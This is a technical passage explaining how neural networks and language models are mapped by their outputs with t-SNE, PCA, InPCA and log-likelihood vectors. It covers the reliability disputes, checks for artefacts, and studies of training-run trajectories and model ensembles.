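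Each network affects the map more in a small collection. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, measured how far a map changes when one point is removed. For data from two overlapping groups, the average change was 6.8% of the map's overall size with 1,000 points and 3.4% with 5,000. These results suggest that maps of thousands of points are fairly stable, but they don't cover collections of 50, where one network is 2% of the data. An analyst can easily test the effect in a collection that small by leaving out each network in turn and rerunning t-SNE.

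The starting positions matter because gradient descent may stop in any of the objective function's many local minima. Van der Maaten and Hinton found that the quality of the result varied little from run to run, but Wattenberg and colleagues found cases where the picture varied a great deal. They ran t-SNE five times on points along a trefoil knot, a closed loop in three dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, two runs gave a circle and three broke the loop in different ways. At 50, all five looked the same apart from rotation and reflection.

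Many analysts start t-SNE from a PCA projection instead of random positions, which tends to give a better overall arrangement. It also makes the result repeatable, but the map may still depend on the starting positions, so testing its stability requires some random starts as well.

### Other projection methods

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the output vectors vary most and plots each network's position along the first two. It preserves as much of the total variance as any projection onto a plane can, so large differences dominate the plot. Plotted distances can't exceed the original ones, so networks that are far apart on the plot must differ, but networks that are close together may still differ in directions the plot leaves out.

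Multidimensional scaling (MDS) starts from a table of distances and is designed to preserve all of them in the map. Classical MDS uses linear algebra, and for Euclidean distances it gives the same map as PCA. Metric MDS moves the points to minimise the stress, usually the sum of (d(i, j) − m(i, j))² over all pairs, where d is the distance in the table and m is the distance on the map. Errors in long distances tend to dominate this sum, so these methods preserve the overall layout better than the fine detail.

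Isomap preserves distances along a curved surface. It links each point to its nearest neighbours and measures the shortest route through these links between every pair of points. It then applies classical MDS to the route lengths. Van der Maaten and Hinton point out that a single stray link can create a false shortcut, and that clusters with no link between them can't appear on the same map.

Like t-SNE, UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) preserves neighbourhoods by pulling neighbours together and pushing other points apart. The user sets a number of neighbours instead of a perplexity. UMAP shares many of t-SNE's weaknesses, and most of the dispute about reliability concerns both methods.

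### The dispute over reliability

There is good theoretical evidence that t-SNE shows strong clusters when they exist. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that it can recover well-separated clusters. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, objected that this proof showed only that each cluster shrinks, and that different clusters could still overlap. They gave conditions under which the clusters also stay apart. The main dispute is about the reverse inference, from clusters on the map to clusters in the data.

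In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argued that biologists should stop relying on these maps to explore their data. In single-cell genomics, each point is a cell, described by the activity of thousands of genes. Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest on the map. The average Jaccard distance, the share of all listed cells that appear on only one of the two lists, was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, two lists of 30 share about 14 cells. The maps also poorly preserved the order of which cell types were closest to one another, with correlations of 0.4 or less.

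Their best-known demonstration was Picasso, a program that forces the cells into any chosen outline, such as an elephant. The elephant preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within them about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, so the researchers concluded that the shapes on such maps are arbitrary.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but argued that they measured the wrong thing, because both concern distances, which t-SNE doesn't try to preserve. They instead checked the ten nearest neighbours of each cell on the map. With t-SNE and UMAP, a vote among these neighbours identified the cell's type more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% for the elephant and PCA. T-SNE and UMAP also preserved more than 15% of the original neighbours, compared with less than 5% for the other two.

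This convincingly answers the elephant example, but it doesn't show that individual neighbours are reliable. Every method preserved fewer than 40% of neighbours. A cell's neighbours on the map are usually of the right type, but most are not its nearest neighbours in the original data. The cell types also came from clustering the same data, which could favour methods that show clusters, although Lause and colleagues got the same result on simulated data with known types. They agree with Chari and Pachter that the maps distort distances and are unsuitable for further calculation but, unlike them, recommend using the maps for exploration, to find hypotheses to test by other means.

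Lause and colleagues found much higher silhouette scores on the maps than in the original data. The silhouette score compares a point's average distance to the other points in its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster, b. It equals (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, so it is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for clusters that barely differ. They took the higher scores as a sign that distances in thousands of dimensions are a poor guide and that preserving them may be undesirable, but a critic could equally say that the maps exaggerate the clusters.

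Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that such exaggeration has no limit. For any data set with clusters, there is another whose silhouette score is an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's, but for which t-SNE has exactly the same set of possible maps. The proof adds a constant to every squared distance, which cancels out in t-SNE's calculations. For example, if squared distances are 0.01 within two groups of networks and 0.05 between them, the silhouette score is 0.55. Adding 10 to every squared distance reduces the score to 0.002 without changing the possible maps. When Bergam and colleagues did this with data from 2,638 blood cells, the weakly clustered version produced a practically indistinguishable map.

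This construction preserves the order of the distances, so every network keeps the same nearest neighbours. The theorem therefore undermines claims about how distinct two clusters are, but not claims about which networks are neighbours. Bergam and colleagues also acknowledge that ignoring the constant can be useful, because random noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Seed-to-seed variation may add such a constant to the distances between trained networks. Ignoring it could reveal a small but consistent difference between two architectures, but the map then can't show how large that difference is compared with the variation between seeds.

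A second theorem shows that, for any two maps t-SNE can produce, there are two data sets of almost equidistant points that produce them, even though their squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small amount. In a demonstration with 200 points, differences of about 1% produced completely different maps. Bergam and colleagues chose these differences deliberately, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary noise would have the same effect. But networks that differ only in their seeds may well be almost equidistant, and their neighbours on the map would then depend on very small differences in distance, which is a reason for caution.

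A single added point can also spoil a map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both groups clearly. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the groups disappeared from the map. In so many dimensions, the average is closer to most points than they are to one another, so it became the nearest neighbour of most of them. The effect is stronger at low perplexities, which small collections need. If an ensemble averages the probabilities of all the networks, its output vector is exactly the average of theirs, so plotting it with its members could have the same effect.

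t-SNE always pulls outliers toward the other points, because each network's joint probabilities total at least 1/(2n), where n is the number of networks. Bergam and colleagues proved that on any large t-SNE map, the gap between one point and the rest is at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest. In practice it was seldom more than 0.2 times. When they plotted 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the others, while PCA kept most of the fraudulent ones separate. A training run that failed completely might therefore appear at the edge of a cluster of good ones.

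Liu and colleagues studied how t-SNE treats intermediate cases. They held a finished map fixed, added one new point to the data, and calculated where t-SNE would place it as they moved it in a straight line from the centre of one group to the centre of another. Near the midpoint, a move of 1% of the distance was enough to make its position on the map jump, because the loss function had two separate minima, one at each cluster. A network with outputs halfway between two groups may therefore look like an ordinary member of one of them, and a jump between two checkpoints on a map may come from a gradual change in the outputs.

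Liu and colleagues proposed two scores for finding unreliable points on a t-SNE map without using labels. The perturbation score measures how far a point moves on the map when its data change moderately, and identifies false separations between clusters. In a test with photographs of objects and textures, t-SNE placed some textures among the objects. The score ranked a misplaced texture above a correctly placed object about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The singularity score measures sensitivity to very small changes and identifies spurious small clusters. It usually falls steeply as the perplexity rises and then levels off. They recommend a perplexity near the point where it levels off, which was 25 for a set of 421 cells.

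None of these studies used collections of trained networks. The theorems apply to any data, but the measured error rates come from cells, images, texts and artificial points, so an analyst who maps networks has to measure that map's errors separately.

### Checks that make a map usable as evidence

The easiest check is to repeat the map. For 50 networks, an analyst might try perplexities of 5, 10 and 15 with ten random starts each, and count how often each pair of networks ends up in the same cluster. A grouping that appears in nearly all of the 30 maps doesn't depend on one particular perplexity or random start. The maps may still exaggerate how separate the groups are, because every run ignores any constant added to all the squared distances.

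Another check is to measure how many of each network's k nearest neighbours are still among its k nearest on the map. The result needs comparing with chance, which is k/(n − 1). A share of 15% with ten neighbours is far better than chance for several thousand cells, but for 50 networks chance alone gives 20%. Trustworthiness is a related measure that also takes account of how wrong each false neighbour is. As defined in *Novel Online Dimensionality Reduction Method*, it is

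M(k) = 1 − (2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))) Σ (r(i, j) − k)

The sum covers every pair (i, j) where j is among the k nearest points to i on the map but not in the original data. Here r(i, j) is j's rank by distance from i in the original data. A value of 1 means the map has no false neighbours. Swapping the roles of the map and the original data gives continuity, which penalises lost neighbours.

A control without clusters shows whether t-SNE produces clumps even when the data has no groups. The control can be a set of random points drawn from a single Gaussian, with the same number of points, average and variation in each direction as the real output vectors. It can also be the same number of networks trained with one design and one procedure, so that only the seeds differ. The analyst maps the control in the same way as the real data, including the same perplexities. If the control map shows clumps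 as distinct as those on the real map, the clumps on the real map are not evidence of groups.

Finally, the analyst should test the claim on the original distances. If two architectures seem to form separate clusters on the map, the average distance between the groups should be clearly greater than the average distance within them. A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce a gap at least as large, by reassigning the architecture labels at random many times. The test should treat each training run as one case, since checkpoints from the same run are not independent. A collection can also be too small to support the claim. Six networks can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect separation would occur by chance one time in ten. With five networks in each group there are 126 ways, and the chance falls below 1%.

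## Maps of training runs

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed usually reach similar accuracy. Researchers have used maps of networks to find out whether such runs also learn similar functions. On t-SNE maps from 2010 and 2019, the runs follow separate paths, but a much larger study using a different projection found that almost all runs follow the same path.

### Runs with and without pre-training

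Erhan and colleagues wanted to know why unsupervised pre-training reduced the errors of deep networks. Pre-training sets the weights of the hidden layers one layer at a time, using unlabelled images. A layer might learn to reconstruct an image from a copy with some pixels blanked out. Ordinary training on labelled images then starts from these weights instead of random ones. The researchers suspected that pre-training confines a network to a small set of functions that work well on new images. The rival explanation was that it only helps the network fit the training images better.

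Erhan et al. (2010) trained 50 networks with pre-training and 50 without it, all with two hidden layers, to classify the MNIST digits. They projected the output vectors for the test images, from every training iteration of all 100 runs, together onto a single map.

On the t-SNE map, networks with and without pre-training started in different regions and stayed there. Runs of the same type moved together at first. After about seven epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images), they separated into long, thin strands and never came close again, especially the runs without pre-training. Erhan and colleagues took this as a sign that each run was settling into its own apparent local minimum, a point where training makes no further noticeable progress. On the Isomap map, the pre-trained networks occupied a separate, much smaller region. They became more alike during training, while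 the other networks became less alike.

Only Isomap could support the claim about size, because t-SNE tends to make tight and loose groups look the same size. Isomap gives more weight to long distances, so it is less suited to showing when neighbouring runs diverge.

The pre-trained networks spread apart on the t-SNE map but draw together on the Isomap map. A change in training speed could explain this. Suppose two runs are always a distance of 1 apart at the same epoch, and each moves by 3 per epoch early in training but by only 0.2 later. Early on, a network's nearest neighbour is the other run's network at the same epoch. Later, its nearest neighbours are earlier and later checkpoints from its own run. t-SNE would probably draw one bundle that splits into strands, although the distance between the runs never changed. The split after seven epochs may therefore mark the point where training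 slowed, and Erhan and colleagues observed that the test error improved little after that epoch. For the networks without pre-training, the growing spread on the Isomap map is better evidence that the runs really separated.

The difference between the two types doesn't depend on either map. It also appeared in a direct comparison of 400 runs of each type. At the same loss (the quantity that training reduces) on the training images, the pre-trained networks consistently had a lower loss on the test images than the other networks. The two types must therefore have computed different functions.

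It is less certain that the pre-trained region is much smaller. Accuracy explains little of the contrast, because two pre-trained networks with the average test error of 1.37% could disagree on at most 2.7% of the images, and two networks without pre-training, with the average error of 1.77%, on at most 3.5%. But the networks without pre-training also trained for longer, which gave their confidence more time to grow and could have spread out their output vectors. A direct test would compare the average distances between the original output vectors after equal amounts of training.

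### Separate islands for separate seeds

Fort and colleagues tried to explain why ensembles work. An ensemble averages the predictions of several copies of a network, each trained from a different seed, and is usually more accurate than a single copy. Averaging would help little if all the copies computed nearly the same function.

In "Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" (2019), Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan trained a small convolutional network three times on CIFAR-10 and used t-SNE to map the softmax outputs of checkpoints from all three runs. Each run formed its own cluster, far from the other two.

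Fort and colleagues also tested whether variants of one trained network could reach the other islands. They made some variants by moving the weights in random directions and others by dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units. For the rest, they drew new weights from Gaussian distributions fitted to the weights late in the run. One version treated each weight separately, and another kept the main ways in which the weights varied together. On the map, all these variants stayed near the run they came from. They concluded that a new seed, unlike these variants, gives a truly different function.

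Sayak Paul and Ayush Thakur repeated much of this work in Weights & Biases' *Understanding the Effectivity of Ensembles in Deep Learning*, and also found a separate trajectory for each seed. They thank Lakshminarayanan, one of the original researchers, for correcting a mistake in their t-SNE projections, but don't say what it was, either there or in the notes to their code, ayulockin's *LossLandscape*. The published version puts the predictions from all runs and epochs into a single array before applying t-SNE, on the grounds that they belong to the same space. Their draft may have projected each run separately, which would have made positions in different runs impossible to compare, but this is a guess.

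### How checkpoints can create islands

Even a correct joint projection can show islands when the runs hardly differ. Suppose three runs supply 50 checkpoints each, and the distance between any two checkpoints is 1 if they come from the same run and 1.01 if they don't. All 150 networks are then almost equally far apart. Each network has 49 possible neighbours in its own run and 100 in the other runs. At a perplexity of 50, t-SNE narrows the Gaussian until those 100 networks share only 0.3% of the neighbour probability. With almost no attraction between the runs, the map shows three islands.

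The share would still be 0.3% if the distance between runs were 1.0001 or 2. t-SNE sets the bandwidth to reach the chosen perplexity, so a smaller gap only narrows the Gaussian. In this example, the share depends only on the perplexity and the number of checkpoints. It rises to 11% at a perplexity of 75 and 24% at 100. An analyst can therefore test the islands by raising the perplexity well above the number of checkpoints per run, or by mapping only the final network from each of many runs.

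The effect could well have influenced the 2019 map. Fort and colleagues don't report their perplexity, but they trained their small networks for up to 40 epochs. With one checkpoint per epoch, a 40-epoch run would supply 40 points, more than the common default perplexity of 30. Sampled variants add even more close neighbours to each run. The islands are therefore good evidence that checkpoints from one run are closer to one another than to those from other runs, but not of how much closer.

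### Evidence from the original distances

Fort and colleagues also directly measured how often networks predicted different labels, which is better evidence than the map. Checkpoints from one run mostly agreed, while the final networks from different seeds disagreed much more.

They then plotted each network's accuracy against its disagreement with the original, corrected for the network's error rate. Networks trained from new seeds had a better trade-off between accuracy and disagreement than any of the four kinds of variant. This was true on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet (a much larger set with 1,000 classes). The gap was wider for harder tasks and more powerful networks.

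They also connected two trained networks by a curved path through weight space along which accuracy stayed fairly constant. The predictions still changed along the path, so networks with similar accuracy can compute different functions even when such a path connects them.

For another comparison, they showed CIFAR-10 networks a set of house-number photographs, for which none of the ten classes is correct. They took five networks of each kind and calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence among their predictions:

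| How the five networks differ | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Different seeds | 0.384 |
| Random directions from one solution | 0.155 |
| Different checkpoints of one run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian that keeps the main joint variations | 0.087 |
| Gaussian that treats each weight separately | 0.034 |

Different seeds gave about 2.5 times as much divergence as different checkpoints. The ratio may differ for ordinary images, since out-of-distribution inputs tend to amplify differences between networks.

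Fort and colleagues varied the starting weights and the order of the training examples separately. Both changed the predictions, but the starting weights mattered more. Runs with the same starting weights and the same order gave identical predictions on processors called TPUs, but slightly different ones on GPUs.

### Intensive PCA

Mao and colleagues used intensive PCA (InPCA) to study far more runs. *Visualizing probabilistic models* (Quinn, Clement and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for probabilistic models in general and demonstrated it on a model of cosmology, mapping the radiation patterns that different possible universes would produce.

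InPCA addresses a problem with large probe sets. Treating a network's predictions for all the images as a single joint distribution makes the overlap between two networks the product of their overlaps on each image. If the overlap is 0.99 on each of 50,000 images, the joint overlap is about 10⁻²¹⁸. The Hellinger distance between joint distributions would then be close to its maximum for almost every pair of networks. InPCA instead takes the negative logarithm of the joint overlap and divides it by the number of images. This gives the average Bhattacharyya distance per image, which is 0.01 in this example. The average is intensive, the physics term for a quantity that doesn't grow with the size of the system.

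The method starts from an m × m table D of these distances, where m is the number of networks, and computes

W = −LDL / 2

where L is the identity matrix with 1/m subtracted from every entry. This removes the row and column averages from D and multiplies the result by −1/2. InPCA then finds the eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of W and their eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, in order of size regardless of sign. The coordinate of network i on axis k is

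x(i, k) = √|λₖ| uₖ(i)

Classical MDS does the same calculation with squared Euclidean distances. Bhattacharyya distances don't always fit into ordinary space, so some eigenvalues can be negative. If sₖ is +1 for a positive eigenvalue and −1 for a negative one, the coordinates on all the axes together reproduce the original distances exactly:

D(i, j) = Σ sₖ (x(i, k) − x(j, k))²

Three networks, one image and two classes are enough to produce a negative eigenvalue. Suppose the networks give class 1 probabilities of 0.999, 0.5 and 0.001. The Bhattacharyya distance is 2.76 between the two confident networks and 0.32 between each of them and the undecided one. If these distances were squared lengths, the networks would form a triangle with sides of 1.66, 0.56 and 0.56, which is impossible because the two short sides add up to only 1.12. InPCA places the confident networks at −0.83 and 0.83 on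 the first axis and the undecided one at 0, but also separates the undecided network from the other two by 0.61 along an axis with a negative eigenvalue. Squared differences on that axis are subtracted, so the squared distance from the undecided network to each confident one is 0.83² − 0.61², or 0.32, which matches the Bhattacharyya distance.

On the map, the undecided network looks much further from the others than it is. Mao and colleagues' maps similarly place some trained networks more than 4 units from the perfect answers, even though the Bhattacharyya distance between them is less than 0.2.

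They measured how well the first d axes represent the table with the explained stress:

1 − √(Σₖ﹥d λₖ² / Σ λₖ²)

The first sum covers only the omitted axes. The score resembles the explained variance of PCA, but the square root makes it stricter. A score of 76% means the omitted axes account for about 6% of the sum of the squared eigenvalues.

### One path for many designs

Mao and colleagues began with 3,120 configurations for CIFAR-10, which combined six architectures, three training algorithms, various batch sizes (the number of images per weight update) and regularisation settings, ten seeds, and training with or without randomly altered images. They excluded about a quarter of the configurations because training failed, so the results apply only to successful training. They also ran a smaller experiment on ImageNet with three architectures.

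| Probe set | Networks | Dimensions | Explained stress, 3 axes | Explained stress, 50 axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 151,407 | 450,000 | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 151,407 | 90,000 | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet, training images | 792 | 49.95 million | 84% | 96% |

Just a few axes therefore captured most of the structure. Mao and colleagues describe the networks as lying on a low-dimensional manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

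As expected, all the runs share a beginning and an end, because a new network usually gives every class about the same probability and a successful one ends close to the correct labels for the training images. These shared end points don't determine the route between them. On the shortest route, the network would learn every image at the same rate, but the runs all stayed well away from that route in the middle of training and followed similar detours.

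The likely reason is that networks of every design learn the same easy images early and the same difficult ones late. Mao and colleagues tested this idea by building a map from only four points: equal probabilities for all classes, the correct answers, an average of networks early in training and an average of networks late in training. They then placed the other networks on this map, except for those far from the main path, and the layout closely matched the original.

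They also compared whole trajectories, matching checkpoints by progress measured along the shortest route instead of by epoch, because some networks learn faster than others. Architecture affected the trajectories most, followed by the training algorithm and batch size. A large residual network followed almost the same path as a small one, but faster.

Different seeds gave very similar paths. On the training images, the median distance between a network and the average of its counterparts from other seeds was about 0.05. Two different configurations were typically about 0.15 apart, and the distance from equal probabilities to the correct answers is 1.15.

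The cause of the low dimensionality remains open. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) uses linear models, which are easier to analyse, to argue that it comes from the task rather than from limits on what the networks can compute. Mao and colleagues also found low-dimensional paths when they trained networks on random labels and on random inputs with no preferred direction, so they attribute the effect partly to the shared starting point.

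### Smooth curves from random walks

A map made with ordinary PCA can suggest structure where there is none. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that takes independent random steps in a space with many more dimensions than steps. They proved that PCA turns its path into a smooth curve. After t of n steps, the point's coordinate on component k is proportional to

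cos(πkt / n)

and the component's share of the variance is

6 / (π²k²)

The first three components therefore account for about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance, or 83% together. Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ − 1. The curve looks like a steady path with one turn, although every step was random.

This happens because independent steps are almost perpendicular in so many dimensions. Two positions on the walk share only the steps up to the earlier one, so their similarity depends on when they occurred, and PCA turns this dependence on time into smooth waves. A simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the theory very well.

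Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein applied PCA to the weights of a linear model and a 50-layer residual network during training. They found that the variance was distributed across the principal components much as in a random walk with a steady drift. Their random-walk theory also applies to output vectors, which usually have far more entries than a run has checkpoints. A smooth arc on a PCA map of a single run is therefore not evidence that training changed direction.

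Independent random walks would not explain the shared path, because they move in different directions. With 100 walks from the same starting point, three components would capture less than 3% of the total variance. Mao and colleagues saw this pattern in the weights, where the variance captured by the leading components fell in proportion to the number of starting points. In the outputs, however, a few axes were enough to describe thousands of runs.

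Capturing a high percentage of the variance doesn't guarantee an accurate map either. When Mao and colleagues applied ordinary PCA to the training-image outputs, three components captured 91% of the variance, but the map exaggerated the differences between architectures and placed the shortest route too close to the routes the networks took in training.

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used PCA in a way that guards better against the artefact. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to continue sequences of numerical examples. A hidden linear rule generated each sequence. The number of different rules in the training data ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one further model was trained on an unlimited supply. A model could memorise the rules or learn ridge regression,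 a general method that also works for new rules.

The researchers gave each checkpoint the same 512 sequences and recorded 16 predictions for each sequence, giving an output vector of 8,192 numbers. They then applied PCA to the checkpoints of all models together. Afterwards, they added the outputs of ideal versions of the two solutions, ridge regression and memorisation, to the map. With an intermediate number of rules, the trajectories first bent towards ridge regression and then turned towards memorisation.

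The bend alone would prove little, especially since the two components captured only 27.5% of the variance. But Carroll and colleagues determined the axes without using the ideal solutions, and the size of the bend changed with the number of rules. They also measured the distances to both solutions in the original output vectors. The error on sequences with new rules first fell and then rose, as it would if a model abandoned a general method for a memorised one.

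### Whether the findings conflict

Mao and colleagues write that networks with the same architecture predict similarly on test images, while Fort and colleagues found that networks from different seeds compute different functions. Both can be right, because they judge the difference between seeds against different baselines. A distance of 0.05 between seeds may be large compared with the distance between late checkpoints of one run, but small compared with the 1.15 that separates an untrained network from a perfect one.

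They also measure the difference between networks in different ways. Suppose two networks give identical probabilities on 90% of the images, and on the other 10%, one gives the two leading classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 while the other reverses them. Their predicted labels differ on 10% of the images, but their average Bhattacharyya distance is only 0.009.

The projections increase the contrast because t-SNE almost ignores long distances, while InPCA emphasises them. The same collection could therefore look like separate strands with t-SNE and a single path with InPCA.

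The choice of images also affects the map. Mao and colleagues first trained some networks on random labels, which took them to distant parts of function space, and then trained them on the correct labels. On the training images, most of these networks joined the usual path within about three epochs. On the test images, they came close to it but moved away and ended with higher errors. This fits the 2010 result, also from test images, that networks with different starting points can remain different after training.

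The main claim that Fort and colleagues made in 2019 therefore stands, but in a weaker form than the islands suggest. They concluded that different seeds reach different "modes", meaning distinct functions, so even a small difference in outputs would count. The label disagreements show that the differences are not trivial, and averaging the predictions of networks from several seeds improved accuracy more than averaging those of variants of one network.

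The 2010 claim that pre-training leads to different functions also holds, and the test losses support it. The claim that each run ends in its own local minimum is harder to establish because it concerns how the loss changes with the weights, which a map of outputs doesn't show. Erhan and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee it. They checked it separately by taking networks trained to tell triangles from squares and moving the weights in seven random gradient directions. The training error rose in every direction, as it would near a minimum, but seven directions are very few for a network with so many weights.

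## Maps of language models from the probabilities they assign to text

The outputs of language models often can't be compared entry by entry, as the output vectors of image classifiers can. A language model reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Developers use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, so the list of possible tokens can differ between models. The 500th probability in one model's output may therefore belong to a different token from the 500th in another's.

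*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing the probabilities that models assign to whole texts. Any two models can be compared on the same paragraph, even if one splits it into 200 tokens and the other into 250.

### The log-likelihood vector

The probability that a language model gives to a text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token, given the tokens before it. These products are extremely small, so researchers use their logarithms, called log-likelihoods, which are the sums of the tokens' log-probabilities. If a text has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, its probability is 0.01 and its log-likelihood is ln 0.01, or about −4.6 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

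If ℓᵢ(x) is the log-likelihood that model i gives to text x, the model's log-likelihood vector for a probe set of N texts is

ℓᵢ = (ℓᵢ(x₁), ℓᵢ(x₂), …, ℓᵢ(x_N))

The probabilities a model assigns to a set of texts serve as its output vector, with one number per text. Each number omits how the model spreads probability over the tokens that did not occur, so a single text gives little information about how two models differ, and the method needs thousands of texts.

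Each model processes the probe set once, without generating any text. For a model with 7 billion parameters, processing 10,000 texts took about ten minutes on one graphics processor. Computing the distances requires no further runs. However, the analyst needs the probabilities, so the method suits models with public weights better than those that only return answers.

### Centring the vectors

Before measuring distances, Oyama and colleagues centre the vectors twice. They subtract each model's mean log-likelihood from its own entries, then subtract the average over all models from each text's entries. The result for model i is qᵢ. The table shows both steps for two models and three texts.

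| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, log-likelihood | −100 | −120 | −140 | −120 |
| Model 2, log-likelihood | −110 | −126 | −154 | −130 |
| Model 1, minus its own mean | 20 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Model 2, minus its own mean | 20 | 4 | −24 | 0 |
| Model 1, double-centred (q₁) | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Model 2, double-centred (q₂) | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The first subtraction removes any constant advantage a model has on every text. The second moves the origin to the average model, which makes the entries easier to interpret without changing any distance. A positive entry in qᵢ means model i gives the text a higher log-likelihood than expected from its own average and the text's general difficulty.

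The squared distance between q₁ and q₂ is 0² + 4² + 4² = 32. Dividing by three, the number of texts, gives about 10.7, which is the variance of the differences (10, 6 and 14) between the original log-likelihoods. Half of this, about 5.3 nats, is the estimated KL divergence between the two models.

### Why the variance approximates KL divergence

Let D(x) = ℓᵢ(x) − ℓⱼ(x). By definition, KL(pᵢ‖pⱼ) is the average of D over texts generated by model i. Averaging D over the probe texts does not estimate this divergence, because it only measures which model fits those texts better. That average can be zero for two very different models if they fit the texts equally well.

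The link to the variance takes four steps:

1. The average of exp(−D) over model i's texts is exactly 1. It is the sum of pᵢ(x) × pⱼ(x) / pᵢ(x) over all texts, and model j's probabilities add up to one.
2. If D is small, exp(−D) is about 1 − D + D²/2. Its average can be 1 only if the average of D is about half the average of D², so the KL divergence is about half the average of D².
3. The average of D is then so small that its square is negligible, and the average of D² is almost the same as the variance of D.
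4. If both models are close to p₀, the distribution that the probe texts come from, the variance over the probe texts is almost the same as over model i's texts.

This gives

2 KL(pᵢ‖pⱼ) ≈ Var(D) ≈ ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² / N

Oyama and colleagues prove the result by treating the models as nearby members of an exponential family, a class of distributions in which the KL divergence between close members is about half a variance. KL divergence is not symmetric, but the estimate is, because the approximation ignores the only terms in which the two directions differ.

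The proof assumes that the probe texts are independent draws from p₀ and that all the models are close to p₀. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many texts, but adding texts doesn't reduce the error from models being far from p₀.

### How well the approximation holds

The proof rarely applies strictly to real language models, because the expansion in step 2 requires D to be well below 1. For example, the base model DeepSeek LLM 7B and its nearest neighbour in the study have an estimated KL divergence of about 131 nats per text. By the formula, the standard deviation of D is √(2 × 131), or about 16 nats, so the two models' probabilities for a text often differ by a factor of millions.

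The formula can still work for large differences. If D is normally distributed over model i's texts, the average of exp(−D) is 1 only if the mean of D is half its variance. A normal distribution is plausible for texts of one kind, because a log-likelihood is a sum over many tokens. It is less plausible for a mixture of program code, court opinions and emails, because one model's advantage over another may vary greatly between them.

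Oyama and colleagues tested the approximation in two ways. They first compared Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta, with its chat version, using a token-by-token variant of the formula. Across texts, the squared distance had a correlation of 0.893 with the exact KL divergence, summed over tokens.

The second test covered every pair among 287 models that use the same tokeniser as Llama 2. The exact KL divergence between distributions over whole texts is extremely hard to compute, so the test used the token-by-token squared distance as a surrogate. The surrogate's correlation with the text-level distance was 0.904, but both come from the same models' probabilities for the same texts, so this is mainly a check of consistency. The two should also be about equal in size, but the scatter plot's axis extends to 50,000 for the text-level distance and to 8,000 for the surrogate.

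*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) tests the approximation more directly. It estimates the KL divergences between eight models from each model's own answers to 10,000 prompts, as the definition requires. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with those from log-likelihood vectors. With 24 models and 1,000 prompts, the correlation was 0.83. In the test with eight models, the vectors also came from the models' own answers, which probably suits the approximation better than a fixed collection of documents does.

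These results are good evidence that the method usually ranks pairs of models correctly by distance, but much weaker evidence that any one estimate in nats is accurate.

### What the raw vectors mix in

For their main maps, Oyama and colleagues applied t-SNE to the raw log-likelihood vectors and not to the centred ones. The two squared distances are related by

‖ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ‖² = ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² + N(mᵢ − mⱼ)²

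where mᵢ is model i's mean log-likelihood. For the two models in the table, the raw squared distance is 10² + 6² + 14² = 332. Of this, 32 comes from the centred part and 3 × 10² = 300 from the difference in means, so 90% of it reflects how well the models predict the texts overall.

Differences in mean log-likelihood can dominate the squared distance in the real data too. Most of the 1,018 models have a mean between about −700 and −500. A gap of 100 nats between two models' means adds 10,000 per text to their squared distance, and a gap of 20 nats adds 400, almost as much as the centred part contributes between Llama 3 8B and its tenth-nearest neighbour.

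A raw map therefore reflects both which texts a model assigns relatively high probability and how probable it rates texts in general. Neighbours tend to have similar mean log-likelihoods partly because the distance includes the means. Oyama and colleagues also provide maps of the centred vectors, which are better for readers who want distance to represent KL divergence.

The choice between raw and centred vectors would matter little if all the models were close to p₀. Oyama and colleagues show in their 2026 paper that the contribution of the means is then negligible, so both give the same distance estimate. In the example, the raw vectors give 55 nats and the centred ones 5.3. A gap this large suggests that the models are outside the range where the proof applies, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't give a dependable estimate.

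### The map of 1,018 models

Oyama and colleagues took 1,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that ran from April 2023 to June 2024. They chose the most-downloaded models with 1 to 13 billion parameters for which the computation worked, and added 18 from DeepSeek. The collection therefore represents small open models of that period and contains many fine-tuned versions (trained further on new data) of a few popular originals.

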